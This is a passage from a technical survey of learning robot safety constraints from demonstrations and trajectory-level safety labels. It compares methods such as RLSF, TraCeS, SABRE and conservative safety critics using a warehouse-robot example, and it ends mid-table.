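The four demonstrations visit 17 cells and leave eight unknown, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible sets of unsafe cells. The lower-cost paths reduce these to three, which differ only in two cells. At least one of the two must be unsafe, but no task has a lower-cost path that crosses one without the other, so further demonstrations would not distinguish the three possibilities.

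On larger problems, many possible unsafe sets usually fit the data. To find the cells that are unsafe in all of them, the method marks one cell at a time as safe and checks whether the integer program still has a solution. If it has none, that cell must be unsafe. In the experiments, the cells identified this way usually covered much less than the true unsafe area.

Part of the shortfall is geometric. If the robot moves at most a distance Δx per step, the method can prove states unsafe only in a shell of that width around the edge of the unsafe area. Any path to the interior must cross the shell first, so the shell is enough to explain why no demonstrator took one. Missing the interior does little harm if the shell is complete, but the shell often has gaps. For instance, when the task cost is path length, a straight line is the shortest path, so a demonstrator who drives straight to the goal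 provides no evidence about what lies on either side.

A preference for smooth shapes, in which neighbouring cells tend to have the same label, can fill the gaps. In one experiment, adding this preference recovered the unsafe area without error. The result then depends on the preference as well as the evidence, and the method no longer guarantees that the cells it marks are unsafe.

### Picking likely violations out of a mixture

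Grids quickly become impractical as state variables are added. A simulated running robot with 18 state variables, each divided into ten intervals, would need 10¹⁸ cells. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Peng and Billard, 2024) trains a neural network instead. Positive-unlabeled learning means training a classifier on examples of one class and an unlabeled mixture of both. Here the demonstrated states are examples of the safe class, and the states the current policy visits are the mixture.

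In each round, the agent practises earning reward under the constraint learned so far. The program keeps only the trajectories that earn more than the demonstration from the same starting point, and then updates the constraint in two steps:

1. It measures how far each state on these trajectories is from the nearest demonstrated states, and labels it unsafe if the distance exceeds a threshold.
2. It trains a classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss to separate the states it has labelled unsafe from the demonstrated ones.

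The program also stores the likely violations from every round, so that the classifier doesn't forget old dangers as the Atari agents did.

Peng and Billard tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a goal without entering obstacles of unknown shape. With four demonstrations in two dimensions and ten in three, the trained policies rarely broke the constraint. In another test, the method had to infer a speed limit from 30 demonstrations. The arm exceeded the limit on 3.5% of steps, compared with 28.1% for an earlier method that treats every state the policy visits as evidence of danger.

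This safety came with many false alarms. In the three-dimensional task, the learned constraint covered 94.2% of the unsafe points, but only 47.6% of the points it forbade were actually unsafe. With a different kind of policy, the figures were 99.9% and 42.1%. A robot arm in open space can still work while avoiding twice the necessary volume, but a warehouse robot in a narrow aisle might have no permitted path.

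The distance threshold determines which error is more common. A low threshold forbids nearly everything not demonstrated, while a high one leaves dangers close to the demonstrated paths unmarked. For the 18-variable robot, the researchers set the threshold by guessing that about 80% of the states visited by an unconstrained policy were violations, which they couldn't check from safe demonstrations alone.

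A companion method needs no distances but makes a stronger assumption. Peng and Billard (2024), in *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay*, first train a classifier to tell demonstrated states from the policy's states. Let f be the share of safe states in the combined data that come from demonstrations. Then

P(safe | state) = P(demonstrated | state)/f.

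If f is 0.4 and the classifier gives a state a 0.3 probability of coming from a demonstration, the probability that the state is safe is 0.75. The threshold for calling a state safe therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The formula holds only if the expert and the policy visit the safe states in the same proportions. If only the policy uses a safe shortcut, the classifier gives the states along it a very low probability of coming from a demonstration, and the formula makes them look unsafe.

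### Forbidding everything outside the demonstrations

A one-class model describes only the safe examples and treats everything else as forbidden. *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023) uses a decision tree to draw boxes around the demonstrated states, splitting the data along one variable at a time. It then converts the space outside the boxes into rules that an engineer can read and check. The loading dock would be forbidden because no recorded state resembles it, but so would every safe place that the drivers did not visit.

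Reward is used at a later stage, when an agent trains under the rules. The program counts how often the agent breaks each rule and afterwards deletes the rules it rarely broke. It keeps the others because a rule that the expert respected but a reward-seeking agent keeps breaking probably describes a real constraint. In an example with one obstacle, this reduces six rules to the one that describes the obstacle. The other five covered places that offered little reward in this task, but another task might make those places attractive.

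Baert and colleagues also claim that the boxes together form a convex set, and they base a safety guarantee on this claim. But a union of boxes is not generally convex, and the two boxes in their own example form a non-convex L around the obstacle.

They then tested whether constraints learned from one task work in another. A simulated robot had to avoid hazards while either driving to a goal or pushing a box there.

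| Task demonstrated | Task performed | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Driving | 13.9 | 27.9 |
| Pushing | Driving | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Pushing | Pushing | 0.6 | 26.2 |
| Driving | Pushing | 0.6 | 54.5 |

Constraints learned from pushing were too strict for driving, and the robot earned almost no reward, while those learned from driving were too lenient for pushing and doubled the cost. The pushing demonstrations were poor because the expert had trouble learning that task even with the true constraint. Still, the results show that a constraint learned from safe demonstrations can be too strict or too lenient, whereas a classifier trained almost entirely on safe labels mainly misses dangers.

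### Why one task is not enough

Demonstrations of a single task leave most states unvisited, and a learner can explain the demonstrations by forbidding all of those states. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) describes learning as a game between two programs. One finds the policy with the highest reward that the current constraint allows. The other chooses the constraint that penalizes this policy most heavily relative to the expert. If the policy includes some random actions, as is common, it occasionally visits every reachable state. Forbidding every state that the expert didn't visit then increases the policy's penalty without increasing the expert's, whether or not those states are dangerous.

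The proposed remedy is to use demonstrations of several tasks that share the same constraint. One driver may have no reason to enter an aisle that another driver normally uses, so a constraint that fits both drivers' demonstrations can't forbid that aisle.

They tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls but incurred a cost of 1 for every step inside them. The ten tasks led from two starting points to different cells on the far side. A network trained on one task learned walls that did not exist and would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training a separate network for each task and combining their outputs did not work either. A single network trained on all ten tasks recovered the approximate layout of the maze.

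The number of demonstrated tasks needed depends on the goal. Kim and colleagues show that a constraint can be identified exactly from as many independent optimal policies as there are state-action pairs, provided that the constraint limits each policy's reward. For a grid of 25 cells with eight moves from each cell, that would be 200 policies. They also prove the more practical result that, with enough randomly sampled tasks, the learned policy will be about as safe as the expert on average over new tasks from the same source.

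Like the bound on the violation rate in the warehouse recordings, this guarantee covers only the distribution the sample was drawn from. If crossing the dock would not have shortened any of the recorded deliveries, the drivers' choices would contain no evidence about whether crossing is forbidden. That would do little harm while deliveries stayed the same, because a planner would not gain by crossing either. But an order from a customer on the far side could make the dock the shorter route.

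### Demonstrators who are not optimal

The drivers may have avoided the dock out of habit, or because nobody told them it was open. The method would then mistake a safe shortcut for a forbidden one. Chou and colleagues allow for imperfect demonstrators by assuming that a demonstration's cost is at most 1 + δ times that of the best safe route. The method then treats a trajectory as certainly unsafe only if its cost is less than the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ. If a drive took 110 seconds and δ is 0.1, a shortcut must take less than 100 seconds to be classed as unsafe.

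Peng and Billard apply the same idea to rewards and keep a trajectory only if (1 − δ) times its reward is at least the demonstration's reward. For the dock, this means 12(1 − δ) ≥ 10, or δ ≤ 1/6. If the operators think the drivers may have missed more than a sixth of the possible reward, the program discards the shortcut as evidence and may miss the drop. A larger δ prevents false alarms about safe shortcuts but makes missed dangers more likely.

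Chou and colleagues also tried the method with people steering around a box and between trees in a driving simulator. They treated alternative paths that cost less than 90% as much as the human's drive as certainly unsafe. Between 90% and 100%, the assumed probability that a path was unsafe fell linearly from 1 to 0. The learned map of unsafe cells had a larger error than in any of their other experiments.

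Kim and colleagues tested imperfect experts by adding random noise to the expert's actions. The learned constraint no longer matched the true one, but the policy trained under it got more reward than the noisy expert and was just as safe. Their method can tolerate such mistakes because it only requires the learner to be at least as safe as the expert. Random noise is a mild test, however, because it affects all places alike. An expert who habitually avoids one safe aisle does so in every demonstration, which looks exactly like a constraint.

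People may also be pursuing different rewards. A driver who takes a longer route to avoid bumps may be acting optimally, but a program that assumes everyone wants the fastest route would infer that the bumpy route is dangerous. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) addresses this by sorting demonstrations into groups with similar preferences. It estimates a separate reward for each group and a single constraint shared by all groups.

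The task cost may also be unknown. *DEMONSTRATE* (Rickenbach, Lee and colleagues, 2025) learns it from demonstrations for a robot arm that follows ordinary-language commands such as "stack all cubes". A detour could reflect either a preference or an obstacle, so the method uses two sets of demonstrations. It learns the task cost from the first set, which comes from situations where obstacles don't affect the best path. The second set comes from situations where they do. For these, the program simulates random control inputs, keeps the trajectories that have a lower cost than the demonstration, and searches for a constraint that every one of them breaks at some step.

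In simulation, collisions ended 11 of 200 runs, compared with 20 of 200 for a system in which a language model writes the task cost and constraints directly. The success rate was much higher for wiping a pan, at 94% against 62%, and similar for the other three tasks. A control program, not people, produced the demonstrations, 20 for each of 90 subtasks. Rickenbach and colleagues describe needing two separate sets of demonstrations as cumbersome. Using two sets also assumes that somebody can tell in advance which situations the obstacles affect.

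### Dangers that depend on the robot's brakes

A safe driver avoids trees and also avoids approaching them too fast to stop. A learner that sees only safe demonstrations therefore can't distinguish violations from infeasible states, where it is too late to prevent a violation. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that an ideal version of inverse constraint learning recovers both as a single set. This can be an advantage, because an ordinary cost function doesn't mark infeasible states.

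The drawback is that the learned constraint depends on how the demonstrator's vehicle moves. Suppose the warehouse drivers used empty robots that stop within one metre, while a loaded robot needs three. A constraint learned from the empty robots would allow full speed two metres from a shelf, where a loaded robot could no longer avoid a collision. A constraint learned from loaded robots would restrict empty ones more than necessary.

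In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) use this kind of constraint to train a safety filter. They start from a simple controller that pursues the goal and ignores safety, and compare its behaviour with the expert's. They train a constraint on the places where the two differ, use it to label thousands of simulated states as safe or unsafe, and train the filter on those labels. In four simulated systems, including a car and a quadcopter, the filter performed about as well as one trained on the same states with their true labels.

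The comparison assumes that the expert departs from the simple controller only to avoid danger. If a pilot flies a wide curve for no particular reason, the method treats the straight path as unsafe, and the filter blocks it. Yang and Sibai note that the learned unsafe area is then larger than the true one.

### Unsafe examples from imagined improvements

All of these methods must predict what would have happened if the expert had acted differently. Most use a simulator or equations of the robot's motion. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses a dynamics model learned from the demonstrations, so nobody has to run an unsafe policy, even to collect training data.

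The program takes a stretch of 24 steps from a demonstration, randomly changes the expert's actions, and uses a model to predict the results. It sums the predicted rewards and adds an estimate of the reward after the last step. If the total exceeds what the model predicts for the expert's own actions, the program uses the altered stretch as an unsafe example. Both totals come from the same model, so a general error in the model doesn't make every alternative look better.

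The researchers prove that such a stretch must contain a violation if the expert is optimal and both the dynamics model and the estimate of later reward are exact. In practice neither is exact, so they treat the result as a guide. The constraint network learns to give the 24 steps a high average score, even though only one of them has to be unsafe. Training also uses the demonstrated states. If a small change of action in one of these states would have raised the reward, the constraint must have kept the expert from making it, so the constraint's boundary should be close by.

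Zhang and colleagues compared the method with ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns from a fixed dataset but needs additional recordings of policies that may break the constraint. In four simple mazes, they measured the overlap between the predicted and true unsafe areas, where 1 is a perfect match. The average overlap was 0.71 for the new method and 0.43 for ICSDICE. For both methods, however, they counted the highest-scoring 15% of positions as unsafe. The test therefore measured how well each method ranked positions, but not whether it could determine how much of a maze was unsafe.

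On five simulated walking and running robots, the new method reduced violations by 35% to 97% compared with ICSDICE. The robots still broke the constraint on 3 to 74 of every 1,000 steps, depending on the task. The learned constraint came entirely from safe data, but the policies learned from recordings that could contain violations, after the learned constraint had filtered out the steps it classified as unsafe.

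The method also needs the true reward and its gradient, meaning how the reward changes with small changes in the action. Replacing the true reward with a network trained to predict reward values raised one robot's violations from 54 to 134 per 1,000 steps. Training the network to match the true gradient as well lowered violations to 51, but that gradient would not be available if the reward were unknown.

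In the warehouse, a mistake in the dynamics model could be useful. A model trained without data on the drop might predict that the robot rolls straight across the dock and arrives sooner than it would on the drivers' route. The program would then label the crossing unsafe. If the model correctly predicted the fall, the crossing would get a low reward and the program would discard it. But if the model overestimated the robot's grip in an unfamiliar aisle, it would wrongly predict a fast route there too, and the program would forbid a safe aisle. The imagined stretches start from recorded states and last only 24 steps, so the program would learn about the dock only if the drivers had passed close to it.

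## Learning state costs from labels on whole trajectories

When a program finds a faster route that no driver took, it can infer that the route breaks the constraint somewhere, but not where. Labels on whole trajectories leave the same ambiguity. Labelling a whole drive unsafe is much easier than labelling every frame, and an accident report or a press of the stop button also applies to the drive as a whole. To learn a cost function from such labels, a learner must work out which states made the drive unsafe.

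### One label for many steps

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) introduces reinforcement learning from safety feedback (RLSF). In each round, an agent practises in a simulator, an evaluator labels some of its trajectories, and the program updates the cost model and the policy. The evaluator watches a whole trajectory and then labels each segment of k consecutive steps, which can be as short as one step or as long as the entire episode. The evaluator labels a segment unsafe if it contains even one unsafe state. The researchers chose this rule because people would be less consistent if they had to decide how many unsafe states were too many.

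Let q_t be the predicted probability that step t is safe. A segment gets the label "safe" only if all its steps are safe, so

P(segment labelled safe) = q_1 × q_2 × … × q_k.

Fitting this product directly to the labels, with a penalty of −ln(1 − q_1 q_2 … q_k) for each unsafe segment, fails when segments are long. If an untrained network outputs 0.5 for each of 500 steps, the product is about 10⁻¹⁵¹ and the penalty is practically zero, so the network learns nothing from unsafe segments. When Chirra and colleagues tried this method, the training updates either vanished or exploded.

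They therefore use a surrogate loss that is easier to minimize. It replaces the probability that at least one step is unsafe, 1 − q_1 q_2 … q_k, with the probability that all steps are unsafe, (1 − q_1)(1 − q_2) … (1 − q_k). The second probability never exceeds the first, so the surrogate is an upper bound on the original loss. The logarithm of this second probability is a sum over steps, so the problem becomes ordinary classification in which every state gets the label of its segment. Many of the "unsafe" labels are then wrong, since a segment with one unsafe state may contain 499 safe ones. The "safe" labels are all correct, and with enough data most safe states should also appear in safe segments.

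### Why the errors lean towards caution

If a state occurs g times in safe segments and b times in unsafe ones, the surrogate loss is lowest at

q = g/(g + b).

The cost model classifies a state as unsafe when q is below one half, which happens when b is greater than g. It therefore misclassifies a safe state as unsafe if that state occurs more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones.

Suppose the warehouse operators label 100 trips of equal length, each as a single segment. The robot enters a narrow aisle on 30 of them and hits a shelf there on 20.

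| Place | Safe trips | Unsafe trips | q | Cost model's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main aisle | 80 | 20 | 0.80 | Safe |
| Entrance to narrow aisle | 10 | 20 | 0.33 | Unsafe (false alarm) |
| Contact with shelf | 0 | 20 | 0 | Unsafe |
| Loading dock | 0 | 0 | Undefined | None |

If the labels are correct and the model fits the counts exactly, it can't miss a danger that the robot has visited, because a violation never occurs in a safe trip. All its errors are false alarms. Chirra and colleagues prove that a policy that stays within the cost limit under the learned costs also does so under the true costs. Shorter segments reduce the false alarms. If the operators labelled each aisle separately, they would mostly label the entrance "safe", although only single-step segments are certain to remove the error.

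The proof assumes that every state occurs in the labelled data. The dock does not, so the formula gives 0/0 there. If the network falls back on the average label, q is 0.8 and the model classifies the dock as safe. If more than half of the trips had been unsafe, the same fallback would have been pessimistic. The default would so become more optimistic as the agent improves and safe segments accumulate.

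As with C-MCTS, RLSF can correct such a mistake only after the agent has acted on it. Chirra and colleagues note that false alarms can last longer, because the agent avoids the places wrongly marked unsafe and gets no new labels there. The robot might never go back to the narrow aisle. To offset the excess caution, they tried adding a constant to the cost limit in one task. The agent earned more reward, but the safety proof fails if the constant is larger than the model's bias, and nobody knows that bias in advance.

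### Which trajectories the evaluator sees

RLSF shows the evaluator a trajectory only if it contains a minimum number of novel states, meaning states with no match in the data labelled so far. The program multiplies each state by a random matrix and keeps only the signs of the results. Two states match if they have the same string of signs, as similar states usually do. As the agent settles into familiar behaviour, fewer trajectories qualify, so the evaluator gets fewer to label without a preset schedule.

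The usual alternative is to ask for labels on the trajectories about which the model is least certain, but this can miss confident mistakes, as ReQueST's uncertainty questions can. In one task with about 2,000 trajectories to label, choosing by novelty gave better results than choosing by uncertainty or at random. However, doubling every number in a state leaves all the signs unchanged, so a robot twice as far out and moving twice as fast might not count as novel. The novelty test also applies only to states the agent has already reached, while ReQueST can ask about imagined ones.

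The number of trajectories shown ranged from about 650, for a simulated swimmer that must not go too far to the right, to about 7,900, for a robot driving to a goal among obstacles. Contact with the small obstacles was so brief that the researchers used single-step segments, so 7,900 trajectories of 1,000 steps needed 7.9 million labels. At the 0.8 seconds per judgement measured in Pong, giving that many labels would take 73 days without a break. The driving tasks also needed single-step labels, because an untrained driver broke the rules so often that every long segment would have been unsafe. A script with access to the true cost function gave all the labels, so the experiments involved no human mistakes.

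One label per episode was enough in seven of the 11 benchmark tasks. In one of these, a robot had to circle close to a boundary without crossing it. RLSF broke the constraint on 1.9% of steps after about 890 labels. Two methods that imitate good trajectories and steer away from bad ones broke it on 11.4% and 35.2% of steps, although they had a label for every trajectory. RLSF came within about 80% of the best run of a standard method with the true costs in seven of the 11 tasks. A cost function trained on a simple wheeled robot's obstacles also guided a four-legged robot to an average cost of 37, under the limit of 40, without new labels.

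### Blaming the step that changes the forecast

RLSF gives every step in an unsafe segment equal blame and relies on other segments to clear the innocent ones. Low and Kumar (2025), in *TRACES*, instead track how the probability that a trajectory is safe changes as it unfolds. Each step's score is

score_t = P(safe up to step t)/P(safe up to step t − 1).

If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.36 at one step, that step scores 0.36/0.9 = 0.4. Multiplying the scores for all the steps cancels everything except the probability for the whole trajectory, which the program can train on a single label. No score can exceed 1, assuming later good behaviour doesn't undo a violation.

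The labels here have a different meaning. A trajectory is unsafe if its total cost exceeds 25, and the model receives neither the costs nor the limit, whereas RLSF knows the limit. The learned policy had an average cost below 25 in all 12 simulated tasks. Low and Kumar also ran RLSF on eight of them, and it met the limit in seven. Four of the eight show the range of results:

| Task | RLSF: cost | TraCeS: cost | RLSF: labels | TraCeS: labels |
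|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot circling | 1.6 | 16.2 | 3,244 | 5,830 |
| Car circling | 33.8 | 11.3 | 7,479 | 4,005 |
| Hopper | 20.4 | 17.1 | 6,690 | 2,993 |
| Two-legged walker | 0.3 | 24.1 | 15,227 | 5,735 |

TraCeS needed fewer labels in six of the eight tasks, but it often used much more of the permitted cost. Both methods started from models pretrained on labelled recordings.

Most of the blame fell on the few steps just after the total passed the limit of 25, with smaller peaks at other violations. This is reasonable because the labels change only when the total crosses the limit, but it makes the scores a poor guide to individual states. The same collision can get little blame early in an episode and a lot later, so the policy needs a summary of the episode so far as an additional input.

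TraCeS probably extrapolates optimistically too. If a trajectory of 1,000 steps has a 90% chance of being safe, a typical step in it scores 0.9999. A network that fell back on its usual output in an unfamiliar state would treat the step as harmless. Low and Kumar choose which trajectories to label using the model's estimate of its uncertainty, and that estimate would not reveal a confident mistake of this kind.

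Both methods need someone to label new trajectories during training. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) uses only offline data, in which a supervisor has stopped each unsafe episode at its first violation. This identifies the violation but not which earlier steps led to it. A network predicts from the first t steps whether the episode will end in a violation, and the cost of a step is the change in that prediction. If a car pulls out and the prediction rises from 0.1 to 0.6, that step's cost is 0.5. A correction at the last step makes the costs add up to the original label, so in theory the best policy stays the same.

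In simulated highway driving and a robot-arm task, each with 5,000 recorded episodes, the method reduced violations roughly fivefold. But Gelo and colleagues point out that the learned costs reflect correlation. Drivers often brake hard just before a crash, so the model might assign a high cost to braking. The method is also limited to the situations its recordings cover.

### Bags of bad drives

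Multiple-instance learning is learning from labels on groups of examples, called bags. In its standard form, a bag is positive if at least one member is positive. RLSF's segments fit this description if the members are steps and "positive" means unsafe. In *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025), each bag instead holds 128 short pieces of trajectories, and the positive members are the good ones.

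Training starts with 50 trajectories known to be bad and 200 unlabelled ones, some good and some bad. Even if only 5% of the unlabelled trajectories were good, a bag of 128 drawn from them would contain at least one good trajectory with 99.9% probability. Its average cost should therefore be lower than that of a bag drawn entirely from the bad ones. The cost model learns to rank the unlabelled bag as lower in cost, using the same formula that DROPJ applies to pairs of clips. The policy then imitates the unlabelled trajectories, giving less weight to those with a high predicted cost.

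Burnwal and colleagues report a median 3.7-fold improvement in safety over the best competing method on six simulated tasks, but the results varied widely. They measured how far each policy's cost exceeded that of a reference policy trained with the true costs. For a four-legged robot with a speed limit, the excess was 0.9, compared with 25.7 for the best competitor. In one circling task, it was 39.2, about eight times the best competitor's 4.8. *OSIL*, a follow-up by Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), allows the unlabelled trajectories to have any level of cost and improved on the best competitor by a factor of nearly 2.8.

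The ranking does not constrain the cost of a state that appears in neither set. A robot trained this way would mostly stay off the dock because it imitates drivers who stayed off it, and the cost model would contribute nothing.

### Allowing only what every candidate rule allows

*Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) gives a stronger guarantee but needs finer labels, each for a single action in a single state. Its algorithm, SABRE, starts with a class of candidate safety rules and discards every rule that contradicts a label. The agent may take an action only if all the remaining rules classify it as safe. Between episodes, a person labels actions in states the agent has seen, including actions it did not take. The agent then looks for states where the remaining rules differ on which actions are safe, using only policies already known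 to be safe.

Suppose the robot stops four metres from the edge of the dock. The operator says that driving one metre forward would be safe, so the robot drives one metre further in the next episode and stops again. This repeats until the robot is one metre from the edge, where the operator says that the next metre would be unsafe. The robot has found the edge without a fall or a recorded violation.

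This guarantee extends to unvisited states and holds with certainty throughout training if the agent has a policy known to be safe, such as standing still, and the true rule is in the class. If all the candidate rules concerned distance from the shelves, they could all classify the dock as safe, and the robot would drive off it. A class flexible enough to include every possible danger creates the opposite problem, because its rules would give conflicting classifications for almost every unlabelled action. An ensemble offers less protection than SABRE because it checks only a handful of rules, which may all give the same classification by chance.

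To find a policy whose reward is within ε of the best safe one, SABRE needs a number of labels proportional to H² log(1/ε) and at least on the order of H⁴/ε episodes, where H is the number of steps per episode. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.001 multiplies the label figure by only 3, but the episode figure by 100. In a small simulated task with five-step episodes, the agent took no unsafe actions in 7,000 episodes and needed labels for about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered. The researchers had designed the task, and the true safety rule was in the class of rules SABRE considered.

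### Certifying a dataset with 200 labels

In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) score whole trajectories rather than assign blame to individual states. A labeller compares short clips and says only which is safer. They train a model on these comparisons and average its output over each recorded trajectory, then train a policy to imitate the trajectories with the best scores.

The researchers work with whole trajectories because comparing clips doesn't always determine the score of each state. If two states always appear in the same clips, raising one score and lowering the other by the same amount leaves every total unchanged. Averaging over hundreds of states cancels much of this error. Reweighting single steps by their scores mostly failed, even when the researchers substituted the true costs. Scoring whole trajectories suits a program that filters recordings, but a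 robot that must judge its next action still needs a cost for individual states.

The program tests the selection with a separate set of labels. Someone labels 200 randomly drawn trajectories as safe or unsafe, depending on whether the episode exceeded its cost limit. The program first considers the 15% of all trajectories with the best scores, which will include about 30 of the 200. If a quarter of the selection were unsafe, a sample of 30 would contain four or fewer unsafe trajectories slightly less than 10% of the time. When the count is that low, the program certifies the selection and tries a larger one, continuing until a test fails. Whatever the distribution of the data, the program has at most a 10% chance of certifying a selection that is more than 25% unsafe.

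With 50 labels, only seven or eight fall within the first selection. Even seven safe labels out of seven would not be enough for the program to issue a certificate, because a selection that was a quarter unsafe would produce that result 13% of the time. The table gives the share of repeated random draws that led to a certificate.

| Task | 50 labels | 100 labels | 200 labels | 400 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
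| Point robot, reaching goals | 14% | 36% | 73% | 94% |
| Two-legged walker | 14% | 27% | 48% | 77% |
| Hopper | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

More labels don't help with the hopper because more than a quarter of even its best-scoring trajectories are unsafe, so the program correctly issues no certificate. For a simulated four-legged robot, it issued a certificate in fewer than 1% of draws, and all of those certificates were wrong. This was still within the 10% limit on wrong certificates, which applies across all draws, but a certificate provides little assurance when certificates are rare.

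The 200 labels do not include the clip comparisons. A classifier trained on 200 trajectory labels alone produced policies within the cost limit on 11 of 15 tasks, compared with 12 for the full method. But training on all the labels leaves none for the test. As in most of these experiments, the benchmark's cost function provided the judgments instead of people.

The certificate covers the training data, not the policy. Only four of the 15 tasks received one, so most of the 12 safe policies had no certificate. For a simulated swimmer, only 14.5% of the selected trajectories were unsafe, yet the policy's average cost was 59 against a limit of 20. Even a policy that imitated only safe trajectories had an average cost of 37, because small imitation errors can carry an agent away from the behaviour it copies. The certificate also doesn't cover unvisited states, so the warehouse recordings would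 get the same test result if the loading dock had no drop.

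## Safety critics trained to overestimate danger

A cost model scores only the state it is given, whereas a safety critic estimates the probability that an action will lead to a violation later. A critic can therefore flag infeasible states, where the cost is still 0. Like cost models, safety critics miss dangers when their training data contain few violations. Training also spreads a critic's error about one unfamiliar action to its estimates for many familiar ones. Several research groups have tried to prevent these problems by training critics to overestimate danger.

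### How predicted danger spreads backwards

A safety critic Q learns from recorded steps. Each step consists of a state s, the action a that the robot took there, the cost c and the next state s′. Training moves Q(s, a) towards the target

c + (1 − c) γ Q(s′, a′),

where a′ is the action that the current policy would choose in s′. This is the rule from Recovery RL, which multiplies a violation's cost by γ for each step back. With γ = 0.99, a recorded collision still raises the prediction ten steps earlier to about 0.90, provided that the policy would repeat the recorded actions.

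The weak point is a′, because the recording contains the result of a, but a′ comes from the policy, and perhaps no robot has ever taken that action in s′. The critic's guess about a′ still becomes part of the target for a recorded step. Suppose the warehouse drivers always turned at the end of the last aisle, while the new policy would go straight across the dock, where the true probability of a fall is 0.5. If the critic predicts 0.002 for going straight, training spreads that low value back up the aisle. Ten steps earlier, the prediction should be about 0.45 but is about 0.0018. A test for unfamiliar states would not detect this error, because the recordings cover the aisle well.

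### Raising the danger of the policy's own actions

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, added a term to the training that pushes these guesses upwards. They adapted conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated reward of actions unlike the recorded ones, and reversed its sign so that it raises estimated danger. The critic minimizes

½ E[(Q(s, a) − target)²] + α (E[Q(s, a)] − E[Q(s, a_π)]),

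where a is the recorded action in a state and a_π is the policy's choice in the same state. The first part is the ordinary update. The second part lowers Q for recorded actions and raises it for the policy's actions, and α sets its strength. If the policy chooses the same actions as the drivers did, equally often, the two averages cancel.

The effect is easiest to calculate for a critic that stores a separate value for every state and action. Let β be the share of recorded visits to a state in which the robot took a certain action, and let π be the probability that the policy chooses it. Setting the derivative to zero gives

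Q = target + α(π/β − 1).

With α = 0.05, the predictions at the end of the last aisle might change like this:

| Action | Share in recordings (β) | Probability under policy (π) | Change in predicted danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.03 |
| Turn right | 0.1 | 0.3 | +0.10 |
| Go straight, onto the dock | 0 | 0.4 | Rises to the maximum |

Going straight has no recorded outcome, so the squared error does not constrain its value. Every update raises that value, from 0.002 up to the cap of 1 that Bharadhwaj and colleagues impose. The high value then enters the targets of earlier steps and spreads back up the aisle, as the false low value did. The effect would be less clean in a neural network, where raising the output for one action also changes the output for others.

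The term responds to unfamiliarity rather than danger, so it would treat a safe shortcut the same way. It also makes turning left look safer than it is. If the true risk were 0.03, the critic would estimate it at about zero. Because the term compares actions only in recorded states, it can discourage a robot from driving onto the dock but does not directly correct the predictions for a robot already there.

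The agent also uses the critic to reject actions while it explores. It draws an action from its policy and carries it out only if Q is at most ε. Otherwise it draws again, up to 100 times, and if no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest Q. The danger threshold is

ε = (1 − γ)(χ − V),

where χ is the permitted probability of failure per episode and V is the failure rate in the previous round of training. With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.03 and V = 0.01, the threshold is 0.0002. If the last failure rate was above 3%, the threshold is negative and no probability can pass, so the agent always takes the safest-looking of its 100 candidates. The almond-pouring robot did worse when it chose this way, probably because the best score in a batch is often a mistake. Overestimating the danger of the policy's actions should make such mistakes rarer.

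### A loose bound and fewer failures

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, each policy update leaves the probability of failure no higher than

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) γ m/(1 − γ)².

Here ζ is the error from measuring the failure rate on a finite sample, Δ is the amount by which the critic overestimates danger, and δ is the limit on how far one update may change the policy. The term m is the largest average change in danger, across all states, from following the new policy for one step. The bound falls as the critic becomes more pessimistic and rises as policy updates get larger.

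With their settings of γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the last term of the bound is about 1,400 × m. The only value of m they can guarantee in advance is 2, which makes the term 2,800, far too large for a bound on a probability. Cancelling it would require an overestimate Δ of 28, which is impossible if the critic outputs probabilities. The bound can be informative only if m is far below 2. Under a second theorem, the total number of failures grows no faster than the square root of the number of steps if χ shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t counts the rounds of training.

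The experiments give better support for the method. In five simulated tasks, a point robot and a car crossed mazes with traps, a robot arm pushed a block without toppling it in one task and without leaving a marked area in another, and a four-legged robot learned to walk. Failures during training fell by up to 50% compared with earlier methods for safe exploration, and the reward was similar or better. One of those earlier methods, which used an ensemble of 20 critics, also came close to zero failures, but much later in training.

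Failures still occurred when χ was 0, mostly early on, before the critic had learned much. The average failure rate dropped below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes. Starting with 1,000 steps labelled by hand as safe or unsafe reduced the car's failures considerably, which suggests that even a small set of labelled examples helps.

Performance was nearly the same with α, which sets the strength of the added term, at 0.05, 0.5 and 5. This makes it hard to say how much of the improvement came from the term and how much from rejecting actions.

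### Why the smaller of two estimates is the wrong one

Picking the best of several noisy estimates makes rewards look too high and costs look too low. To counter the bias in rewards, TD3, a widely used algorithm for ordinary reinforcement learning, trains two reward critics and uses the smaller estimate. If an engineer reuses this code for a cost critic, it will choose the less cautious estimate, because a smaller cost means less predicted danger.

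Take one of the warehouse routes with a true cost of 0.03, a limit of 0.02 and prediction errors with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the errors of two critics are independent, the choice of rule has a large effect:

| Estimate used | Average estimate | Chance that the route appears to meet the limit |
|---|---|---|
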